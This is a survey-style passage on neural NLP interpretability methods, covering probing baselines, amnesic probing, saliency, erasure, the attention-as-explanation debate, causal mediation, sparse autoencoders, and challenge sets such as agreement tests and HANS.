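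Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to the representations of several recent language models, then calculated the probes from the fitted formula. These probes performed about as well as trained ones. This is some evidence that trained probes find structure in the representation rather than merely creating it, although the fitting procedure also had access to the words and their roles. All the sentences had the form "the ___ will ___ the ___", so the subject was always the second word, and the experiment cannot separate grammatical roles from positions in the sentence.

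### What to compare a probe's score with

Even a selective probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property it is supposed to find. The best-known example is part of speech, which correlates with the word itself. Like the taggers that used no context, a probe can reach over 90% accuracy even if the hidden representation encodes little more than the word's identity.

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued more generally that a hidden representation cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, a point Garg also uses. A parser can already find the structure from the words, so a successful probe shows at most that the network has made the information easier to extract. The probe's score means little unless we know how easy the information was to extract to begin with.

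Garg proposes measuring a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a classifier can predict from simple properties of the input, such as sequences of letters, and the ceiling is what the full input makes it possible to predict. The normalised score is:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.6 has covered only a fifth of the available distance.

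Garg applied this to several well-known studies of language models, setting the ceiling to 1 where it was unknown. One study had trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden representations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only short sequences from the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the scores are almost no evidence about whether the model represents its users.

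Another study had claimed that models represent whether a statement is true, and its probes passed a harder test. Garg trained the text classifier on statements comparing numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, where it scored 49%, no better than guessing. The study's published probes, trained and tested on the same two kinds of statement, scored 97%. They achieved about 94% of the possible improvement over the classifier's score.

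A study of the board game Othello shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which property the researcher looks for. A network had learned the game from lists of moves. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate, below the 80% baseline from a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored later flips. A linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was 99% accurate, well above the baseline of 81%. A linguist who probes only for traditional categories could similarly miss a distinction that the network makes in a different way.

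Garg's floors depend on the choice of classifier, and a better classifier might raise them. The work is a recent preprint by a single researcher, but its comparisons are simple enough for others to repeat.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address correlated properties by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe uses named features to reconstruct the network's hidden representation. They remove one group of features at a time, retrain the probe, and measure how much of the variation in the representation it can no longer explain. This is the older feature ablation method, except that the model predicts a hidden representation instead of linguistic labels.

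Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT, using word embeddings from a separate program to represent vocabulary and an automatic parser to supply syntactic features. Removing the vocabulary made the reconstruction worse than removing the syntax did, but removing the syntax still hurt the reconstruction when the vocabulary was available. They concluded that BERT encodes syntactic information that words alone cannot explain. The conclusion is plausible, but their syntactic features included word position and sentence length. BERT receives word positions as part of its input, so some of the effect may have little to do with grammar.

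Ordinary and encoding probes differed most clearly on a speech network trained to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the network's top layers better than chance. But removing the speech-sound features from the encoding probe hardly affected its reconstruction of those layers, which represented almost only the speaker. An ordinary probe can therefore detect a property that accounts for a negligible part of the representation.

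### Information that a network does not use

The more serious objection to probing is that a network may contain information without using it. Belinkov and Glass illustrate this with a translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017). A classifier correctly predicted tense from the encoder's sentence representations about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. If both figures refer to the same sentences, the classifier was right and the translation wrong in at least 11% of them. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some of the information was lost during decoding.

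Cífka and Bojar (2018) compared several translation networks and found that translation quality was negatively correlated with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the networks' representations. A developer who chose a network by classifier accuracy might therefore have picked one of the worse translators.

One reply is to remove the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this amnesic probing in their 2021 paper of that name. The procedure starts with a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. If w is the direction the probe uses, scaled to length 1, then subtracting that direction from the hidden representation h gives:

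h′ = h − (w · h) w

The probe can no longer distinguish the labels along this direction, but another probe might find the same information in other directions. The researcher trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than guessing. In the two-unit example, removing the direction for number would give "the dogs barked" and "the dog barked" the same representation, while past and present tense would remain distinct.

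The changed representation then continues through the network. If BERT becomes worse at predicting masked words, it was probably using some of what was removed. Removing directions also does general damage to a representation, so the researchers compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions, so an ordinary probing score was a poor guide to what the network used.

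Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that probing classifiers are unreliable for removing concepts. If a probe for part of speech relies partly on a correlated property, such as word frequency, the removal procedure also removes some information about that property, and this loss may be what harms the predictions. A linear procedure can also leave behind information that later, nonlinear layers may still be able to use.

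These criticisms seem to have affected research. Graichen and colleagues found that the number of probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov published an influential critique of the method. They link the fall to growing awareness of probing's limitations, but this is probably not the only reason. The number of papers on syntax in Transformers also peaked in 2022, and researchers were turning from BERT-like models to models that predict the next word.

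Interventional studies are still uncommon, making up only 19% of those in the review, which covers work up to July 2025. The rest only observed the network. Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. This rate may be inflated, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge, because positive results are easier to publish. It also hardly varied across syntactic phenomena, although models handle some much better than others in their output. Probe success therefore cannot be a good measure of how well a model uses syntax.

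Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined the gap during training between the information a probe can read from a model and the information the model uses in its answers. The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At every size, a linear probe could identify the target property with an AUROC of at least 0.99 after 1,000 training steps. The models' own answers took far longer to reflect the property. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the end of training.

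Xun then pushed the hidden representation along the direction the probe had found and compared the effect on the correct answer's score with that of same-sized pushes in random directions. The push had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It hurt the score in four early cases and helped in one. About two of 48 comparisons would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the one positive result is weak evidence of an effect.

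The study is a single-author preprint, and its results were inconclusive on both hypotheses that Xun registered in advance. A nearly perfect probe so early in training may also mean that the property was easy to read from the prompt, which Garg would call a high floor. But the pushes may have failed for a simple reason, similar to the problem of overlapping features in log-linear models. Suppose two hidden units both track the subject's grammatical number, and later layers use only one of them. A probe can spread its weight over both units, or rely entirely on the unused one, and still be right every time. Pushing the unused unit would have no effect, even though the network represents number and uses it.

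## Finding what caused a particular prediction

Probes describe what a network represents across many sentences, but a developer may want to know why it gave a particular answer. In the "Washington" example, the log-linear model's weights showed exactly how much each feature, such as "said", contributed. A network provides no such breakdown, so researchers have tried to recover one by attribution, which assigns shares of a prediction to the input words or to values inside the network.

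### Gradients

Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust parameters, can also measure how sensitive the output is to each number in a word's embedding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted this idea from computer vision. They treated the score S that a network gives to a class as if it were a linear function of the embedding e:

S(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S/∂e

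The saliency of each number in a word's embedding is the absolute value of the derivative of the score with respect to that number. A word is salient if small changes to its embedding would change the score a lot.

In a log-linear model this approximation is exact, because the derivative of a label's total with respect to a feature is the feature's weight. In a neural network the derivative depends on the input. Suppose a hidden unit limits its value to the range from −1 to 1, and the word "hate" alone gives it a sum of 3. The unit's value is 1, and slight changes to the sum don't affect it, so the derivative is zero. But deleting "hate" would lower the value to 0. Saliency therefore measures sensitivity to small changes, which can be very different from a word's contribution. Taking the absolute value also hides whether the word counted for or against the class.

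Li and his co-authors tried the method on three recurrent networks that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency for "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had high saliency only in the second clause. Yet it classified the full sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, with high confidence. The network must have relied on the first clause, even though saliency there was low. The researchers suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks.

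### Erasing words and units

A more direct method is to remove something and run the network again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with words, hidden units and single numbers in an embedding. Let S be the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so that a lower S is better. The importance of an item d is the average relative increase in S when d is erased:

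I(d) = average of (S without d − S) / S

(The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its reported scores match the order used here.) An importance of 1 means S doubles when the item is removed. A negative importance means the network does better without the item.

One experiment used GloVe embeddings, learned from unlabelled text, with 50 numbers per word. The 31st number was by far the most important on almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, the 26th became the most important. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread over the remaining numbers and performance did not drop. Both numbers were correlated with word frequency, which the network could evidently get elsewhere. As with "said" in the log-linear model, retraining let the network compensate for the loss.

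Negative scores helped find errors. The sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" is a negative judgement of a film, and erasing "revelatory" reduced S by 90%. Other high-ranking cases included praise in phrases such as "i should be enjoying this". A developer can conclude that the network relies too heavily on positive words relative to the construction around them.

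Erasing one word at a time fails when several words each provide enough evidence for the label. In "a dreadful, pathetic film", deleting either adjective might not change the label. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the network's decision. A hotel review of 120 words, the average length in their data, has about 10³⁶ subsets of words, so they trained a second program to find an approximate answer. Its reward for changing the label was 1 divided by the number of words it removed.

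The program often picked out phrases about the relevant aspect of the hotel, such as its rooms or location. However, one of the networks it explained predicted the correct rating for rooms, on a scale of one to five, only 29.8% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a support vector machine that used single words as features. Erasure also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so a network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text.

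### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to offer an explanation without extra computation, because the network already computes them to make its prediction. Researchers often shaded each word according to its weight and presented the darkest words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main networks used a bidirectional LSTM to produce a hidden representation at each word, then averaged these representations, weighted by attention.

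They first compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. For IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about two thirds of the pairs. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, τ was about 0.65. The rankings from gradients and from leaving words out generally agreed more with each other than with attention.

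Next they changed only the network's attention weights. One negative review included the phrase "what a waste of time", and the original weights highlighted "waste". The network gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. The researchers also found weights that highlighted "was" instead and still produced 0.01. A reader shown these weights would have drawn a different conclusion about why the network gave that score.

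Jain and Wallace searched systematically for such alternatives, looking for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that were almost as different as possible. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital records. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the weights did affect the output, probably because only a few specific words indicate diabetes.

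The results are less strange given that the hidden representation at "was" can also contain information about "waste". In the extreme case where every position has the same representation h, the weighted average is h whatever the weights are, because they add up to one.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the other experiments. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them, and had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation does not make the original one false, especially when a network can reduce well over a hundred words to a single number in many ways.

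They then checked whether the networks needed attention. When every word had equal weight, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Changing the weights could make little difference on these datasets, so they excluded both from the later tests.

For a fairer search, they trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. On the film reviews, one such network had an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902, although its attention differed considerably. The differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by adjusting the weights for each text separately, but the stricter test still showed that networks can make nearly the same predictions with different attention.

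Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test asked whether the weights were useful outside the network that had learned them. They trained a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation and combined the results using weights from various sources. The scores are F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
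| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the classifier more than the weights it learned, and the deliberately different weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

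Both positions partly hold because they concern different questions. The table shows that attention tends to pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words in a given case. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. They thought it could still provide a plausible one, which makes sense to people but may not match how the network reached its decision.

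*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that researchers use saliency methods to find how much each input word contributed, since these methods exist for that purpose. This is sensible advice, but saliency is not a reliable standard either, as the sentence about the interesting plot shows, and Jain and Wallace did not claim that it was. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) had already combined saliency with attention by calculating how sensitive a decision was to each attention score. In one example, this identified the contradiction between "is playing" and "taking a nap", which the attention weights alone did not make clear.

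A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. The 2019 experiments also provide little direct evidence about Transformers, which have many sets of attention weights in every layer instead of one set just before the output.

### Changing hidden values

Gradients, erasure and attention mostly assign importance to words. To find out whether a network uses a property such as grammatical number, researchers have to change the hidden values that seem to represent it. The study of tense in translation showed that detecting a property with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it.

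Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model slightly preferred the incorrect "suggest". The researchers trained probes to predict from the hidden values at each word whether the verb was singular or plural. In sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, well before the verb and before any other noun could cause confusion.

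The researchers therefore stopped the model after the subject, used the probes to predict the verb's number, and compared the predictions with the correct answer. They then moved the hidden values a small step in the direction that reduced the probes' error before letting the model continue. In the example, the score for "suggests" hardly changed (from −5.75 to −5.69), but the score for "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, so the correct verb, "suggests", now had the higher score.

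Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test contained only 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these gains correspond to 3 and 18 more correct answers. The nonsense sentences are therefore much better evidence, though the paper's conclusion emphasises the larger percentage.

Contrary to Belinkov and Glass's account, Giulianelli and colleagues also checked the model's overall quality in the published paper. They compared how well it predicted a small corpus with and without the intervention, and found no strong differences. However, the method is impractical for correcting a model because it requires the right answer in advance.

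Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used values from another sentence instead of a probe. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of Transformer language models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the relative change in this ratio:

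13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The researchers then split the effect of the change into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen part of the network, such as a hidden unit, and a direct effect, which bypasses it. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the unit the value it would have had with "man", so any change in the ratio must have come through that unit. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the unit at its value for "nurse".

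The researchers applied the same idea to attention with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the model's probabilities for two endings, "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They then replaced "she" with "he" and copied the resulting attention weights into the original sentence. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and changing the weights of just 10 matched the effect of changing all 144. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the result for all 144 was partly a balance between heads with opposite effects.

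This experiment also avoids part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because the model itself produced the new weights, although for a different sentence. Vig and colleagues also found that the effects were nearly additive. The sum of the effects of changing each head separately was within 11.3% of the effect of changing them all together. At least for this task, a list of contributions from attention heads is fairly close to the breakdown that a log-linear model provides.

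A correlation between hidden values and a property shows that someone could predict the property from those values. If changing the values changes the output, then the output depends on them, at least in the sentences tested. Seeing no change is weaker evidence that the output doesn't depend on them, because another unit may supply the same information.

An intervention may also change more than the property under study. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore counts the removal of a concept as successful only if it damages behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour unchanged. A concept may still have influence after its removal, even if a probe can no longer find it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studied image classifiers, points out that later parts of the network may already have incorporated the concept.

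### Learned features

Intervening on individual units is awkward because one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call this polysemanticity. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in the newer sense (directions in a hidden representation) without deciding in advance which properties to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a hidden representation h, calculates a strength fᵢ for each of its features, and tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions dᵢ:

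fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts u, c, d and b to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Features usually far outnumber hidden units, but the penalty keeps most strengths at zero for any one word. A larger λ makes the result sparser and the reconstruction worse. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

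The earlier example with two hidden units shows that this objective need not recover a linguist's categories. An autoencoder with four features could have one each for plural, singular, past and present. Two features would be active in every clause, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could instead have one feature for each combination, such as "plural and past". Only one would be active in each clause, with a strength of 1.41. Both versions can rebuild the hidden values perfectly, but training would favour the second because its penalty is smaller.

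After training, researchers try to name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained autoencoders on the hidden representations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at a very high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This result supports naming the feature after the bridge but does not prove that the name covers everything the feature responds to.

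People define a hand-written feature before a program checks whether it applies, but they have to infer what a learned feature means from a calculation that already exists. The list of learned features is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in an autoencoder with 34 million features. Two researchers who apply Ratnaparkhi's templates to the same corpus will get the same features, but learned features can differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When the autoencoder had 131,000 features, only about 30% of them were shared between runs.

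*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on features learned by sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes, including in difficult conditions such as scarce data or incorrect labels. The autoencoder features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. An ordinary probe is therefore the natural first choice for a developer who already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples. Autoencoders are more useful when the relevant property isn't known in advance.

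*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that some autoencoder features had overlapping values for different concepts, as did some units of the original model. Switching off such a feature to remove one concept could therefore damage others. The paper proposes strongly reducing a feature's value only when it lies in a range typical of the target concept.

Researchers have nevertheless used learned features to trace individual predictions in large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation, built from features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for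 Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This method comes closest to the "Washington" table because it lists named properties with the contribution of each, and it includes the steps in between. But the contributions are exact only for the approximation, which does not fully reproduce the original model. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why the model used information from one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

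## Testing systems one linguistic phenomenon at a time

Probes and interventions require access to a network's hidden values, but a researcher who can see only the output can still choose inputs that test one ability at a time. This is useful because two systems with the same average score can behave differently. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based German-to-English translation system that both had a BLEU score of 34.5. The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of the words that never occurred in its training data, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. But it left out an estimated 3,769 of 64,379 words, compared with 2,274 for the phrase-based system.

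The neural system's mistakes were again harder to notice. Neither system had seen the verb "einkesselte" ("closed in on") in training. The phrase-based system left the German word in its English sentence, while the neural system wrote that the police "stabbed" the man.

An end-to-end network has no tags or parse tree to check after a poor score, so a developer has to work backwards from its right and wrong outputs. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, gave this as one reason for a new kind of test. They wrote that it was usually clear which phenomena earlier statistical systems handled badly and why.

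### How to build a test for agreement

A challenge set is a test set built to examine particular linguistic phenomena. Ordinary benchmarks use sentences from corpora, so common constructions dominate the score. To build a challenge set, a researcher chooses a phenomenon and writes or finds pairs of sentences that differ only in that respect. The researcher then checks which sentence in each pair the system scores higher.

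Subject-verb agreement is a good example. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor.

A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

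P(w₁ … wₙ) = Πₜ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The correct sentence and the version with "is" both begin with "The keys to the cabinet", so the probabilities of those words cancel out in a comparison. The researcher only needs to compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. If the model gives "are" 0.04 and "is" 0.07 (invented numbers), it fails the item.

A model could pass this item just because it prefers "are" everywhere. To rule that out, the researcher varies the number of both nouns:

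| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Verb that matches the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |

A system that always matches the verb to the nearest noun gets two of the four right, and so does one that always chooses "is". In ordinary text the nearest-noun rule would do much better, because the subject is often next to the verb.

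### Test suites before neural networks

This kind of test is older than the neural systems it is now mostly used on. Belinkov and Glass cite "test suites" for machine translation from as early as 1990. In 1996 Lehmann and colleagues wrote that a good suite needs systematic coverage, control over the data, both grammatical and ungrammatical examples, and an attempt to be exhaustive. They acknowledged that corpora have the advantage of containing naturally occurring language. In the same year, Cooper and colleagues built a suite for testing how systems handle meaning, with examples of quantifiers, plurals, pronouns, ellipsis and other phenomena.

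According to Belinkov and Glass, a gap of a couple of decades followed. In a footnote, they speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced the suites. Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which fits that explanation but is not direct evidence for it.

The practice did not disappear completely, either. Belinkov and Glass themselves cite a translation test suite from 2001. Between 2009 and 2011, three groups of parsing researchers argued for testing on selected types of dependency instead of a random sample of sentences. The parser error studies described earlier had a similar aim, but they sorted the errors parsers made on ordinary text.

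The newer challenge sets usually cover a few phenomena and include fewer ungrammatical examples. Handwritten sets typically have a few hundred items, while programs can generate or extract far more, in one case over a million. Some newer sets also draw on older work. One translation test, which covers 120 phenomena, takes part of its design from Lehmann and colleagues. The GLUE benchmark for language understanding has an analysis set that extends Cooper and colleagues' categories.

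### Neural and phrase-based translation compared

As neural translation began to replace phrase-based systems, *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared the two on the same sentences, translated from English to German. According to Isabelle and his colleagues, the study compared the systems' translations with versions corrected by professional translators, and used the differences to detect several types of error automatically. The neural translations needed less correction overall and had substantially fewer errors in word choice, word forms and word order, but their quality fell faster as sentences became longer.

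Isabelle and colleagues wrote their own test sentences. Each of the 108 contained one difficulty in translating English into French, such as:

The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us.

The French verb has to be plural to agree with "appels" (calls) instead of "mère" (mother). Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, in this case whether the subject and verb agreed, and ignored all other mistakes. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations. Nearly all the words in the sentences occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so rare vocabulary did not cause the failures.

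The sentences covered three kinds of difference between the languages. Some, like the one above, required French word forms that carry information missing from the English. Others depended on a particular word, as when "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John" and the two names switch places. The rest concerned sentence structure. In translating "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", for example, the preposition has to move to the front of the clause in French.

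| System | BLEU on ordinary text | Word forms | Particular words | Structure | All 108 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 34.2 | 16% | 42% | 33% | 31% |
| Phrase-based, with extra French text | 36.5 | 16% | 46% | 33% | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 72% | 52% | 40% | 53% |
| Google's neural system | not measured | 65% | 62% | 75% | 68% |

The extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its challenge-set score by only one percentage point. The neural system, which did not use the extra text, scored only 0.4 BLEU points above the phrase-based system with the extra text but 21 percentage points above it on the challenge set. Judged by BLEU alone, adding the text to the original phrase-based system helped almost as much as replacing that system with the neural one (2.3 points against 2.7).

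The size of the neural advantage is less certain. Isabelle and colleagues chose the sentences partly based on known weaknesses of phrase-based systems, which favours the neural ones. Many of the detailed results also rest on only three sentences each. For example, when a noun came between the subject and the verb, the phrase-based system got none of the three sentences right and both neural systems got all of them right.

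The phrase-based system trained on the same data as the neural one translated three of six common idioms correctly, while the neural system translated none. Isabelle and colleagues called idioms the only exception among the clear differences, which otherwise favored the neural system. This phrase-based system also did better on sentences like "I brushed my teeth", translating three of six correctly while the neural system translated one, but that difference may be too small to count as clear.

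Koehn and Knowles varied the conditions of translation instead of its grammar. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on different amounts of text, from about 0.4 million English words to 385.7 million:

| English words in the training data | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

When trained on the least data, the neural system turned a sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination. Even when trained on all the data, it did worse than the phrase-based system on sentences of 60 or more word pieces, and its translations of sentences of 80 or more were far too short. The results on long sentences confirm what Bentivogli and colleagues had found for a different language pair.

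### Agreement in recurrent networks

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) applied the agreement test on a much larger scale. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences containing a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM to predict from the words before the verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. They kept 90% of the sentences for testing because difficult cases are rare in ordinary text.

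The network was wrong 0.83% of the time, and a version given only the common nouns, in order, was wrong just 4.2% of the time. About 95% of the cases could therefore be solved with almost no information about sentence structure, so high overall accuracy was poor evidence that a network had learned grammar.

The difference was much clearer when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full network's error rate was 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, compared with 46.4% for the version given only common nouns. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, while versions given only nouns had error rates of up to 84%. The full network must have used words other than nouns to find the subject.

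The model relied heavily on small grammatical words. When a relative clause contained one attractor, its error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word such as "that", and 25% if this word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". Developers used to find this sort of specific weakness by examining features.

A failed item needs as much interpretation as a passed one, because not every error was a failure to find the subject. In "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", the writer treats a plural noun as a single thing, and nothing before the verb shows this. "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed" has no plural noun, but the network may have read "drives" as one.

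Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as a language model, to predict only the next word. It chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases, more often than the version that saw only nouns, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. They then tested a language model from Google with almost 2,000 times as many parameters. On sentences with one attractor, it made errors in 28.5% of cases, compared with 32.6% for the small model. They concluded that learning to predict words was not enough for a network to learn agreement, and that it needed direct training on the task.

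Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. Using the same test, they found that LSTM language models do learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Google's model had plenty and still failed. Differences in training may also have mattered.

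### Shortcuts in the data

Other tests showed that some systems gave right answers for reasons unrelated to the task. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). For two large English datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit these labels. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock".

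The label depends on how the two sentences are related, so a program given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues gave only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that uses a text's words and pairs of neighbouring words. It predicted 67.0% of the labels correctly on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI.

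The workers' wording contained clues to the labels. For example, they often used "not" or "never" to write a contradiction, so "not" was evidence for that label regardless of the premise. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) repeated the experiment on clinical text and found the same problem, reaching an F1 of 62.6, compared with 33.3 for always choosing the same label.

These experiments show that a shortcut exists, but not whether a particular network uses it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tried to find out by testing networks on MultiNLI with the premises removed. On one of the two development sets, BERT's accuracy was 35.5%, almost the same as the 35.4% from always choosing the most common label, and two other Transformers did no better. Two networks based on bidirectional LSTMs scored 37.4% and 45.2%.

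The paper takes this as a sign that the Transformers do not exploit the clues. The inference is weak because inputs without a premise are unlike anything in the networks' training data. A network might give all such inputs the same label, and would then score about a third even if it relied on words like "not" when there was a premise.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had used a better design in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI predicted entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This rule often works, since a sentence often entails another that repeats part of it. They built a test set, HANS, in which the rule is right for half the items and wrong for the other half. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" in the same order, but doesn't entail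 it.

All four networks tested, including BERT, did well when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they usually scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Missing input cannot explain the failure, since the networks received both sentences in full. Adding examples of this kind to the training data improved the results considerably, which suggests that much of the failure came from what the networks had learned from MultiNLI.

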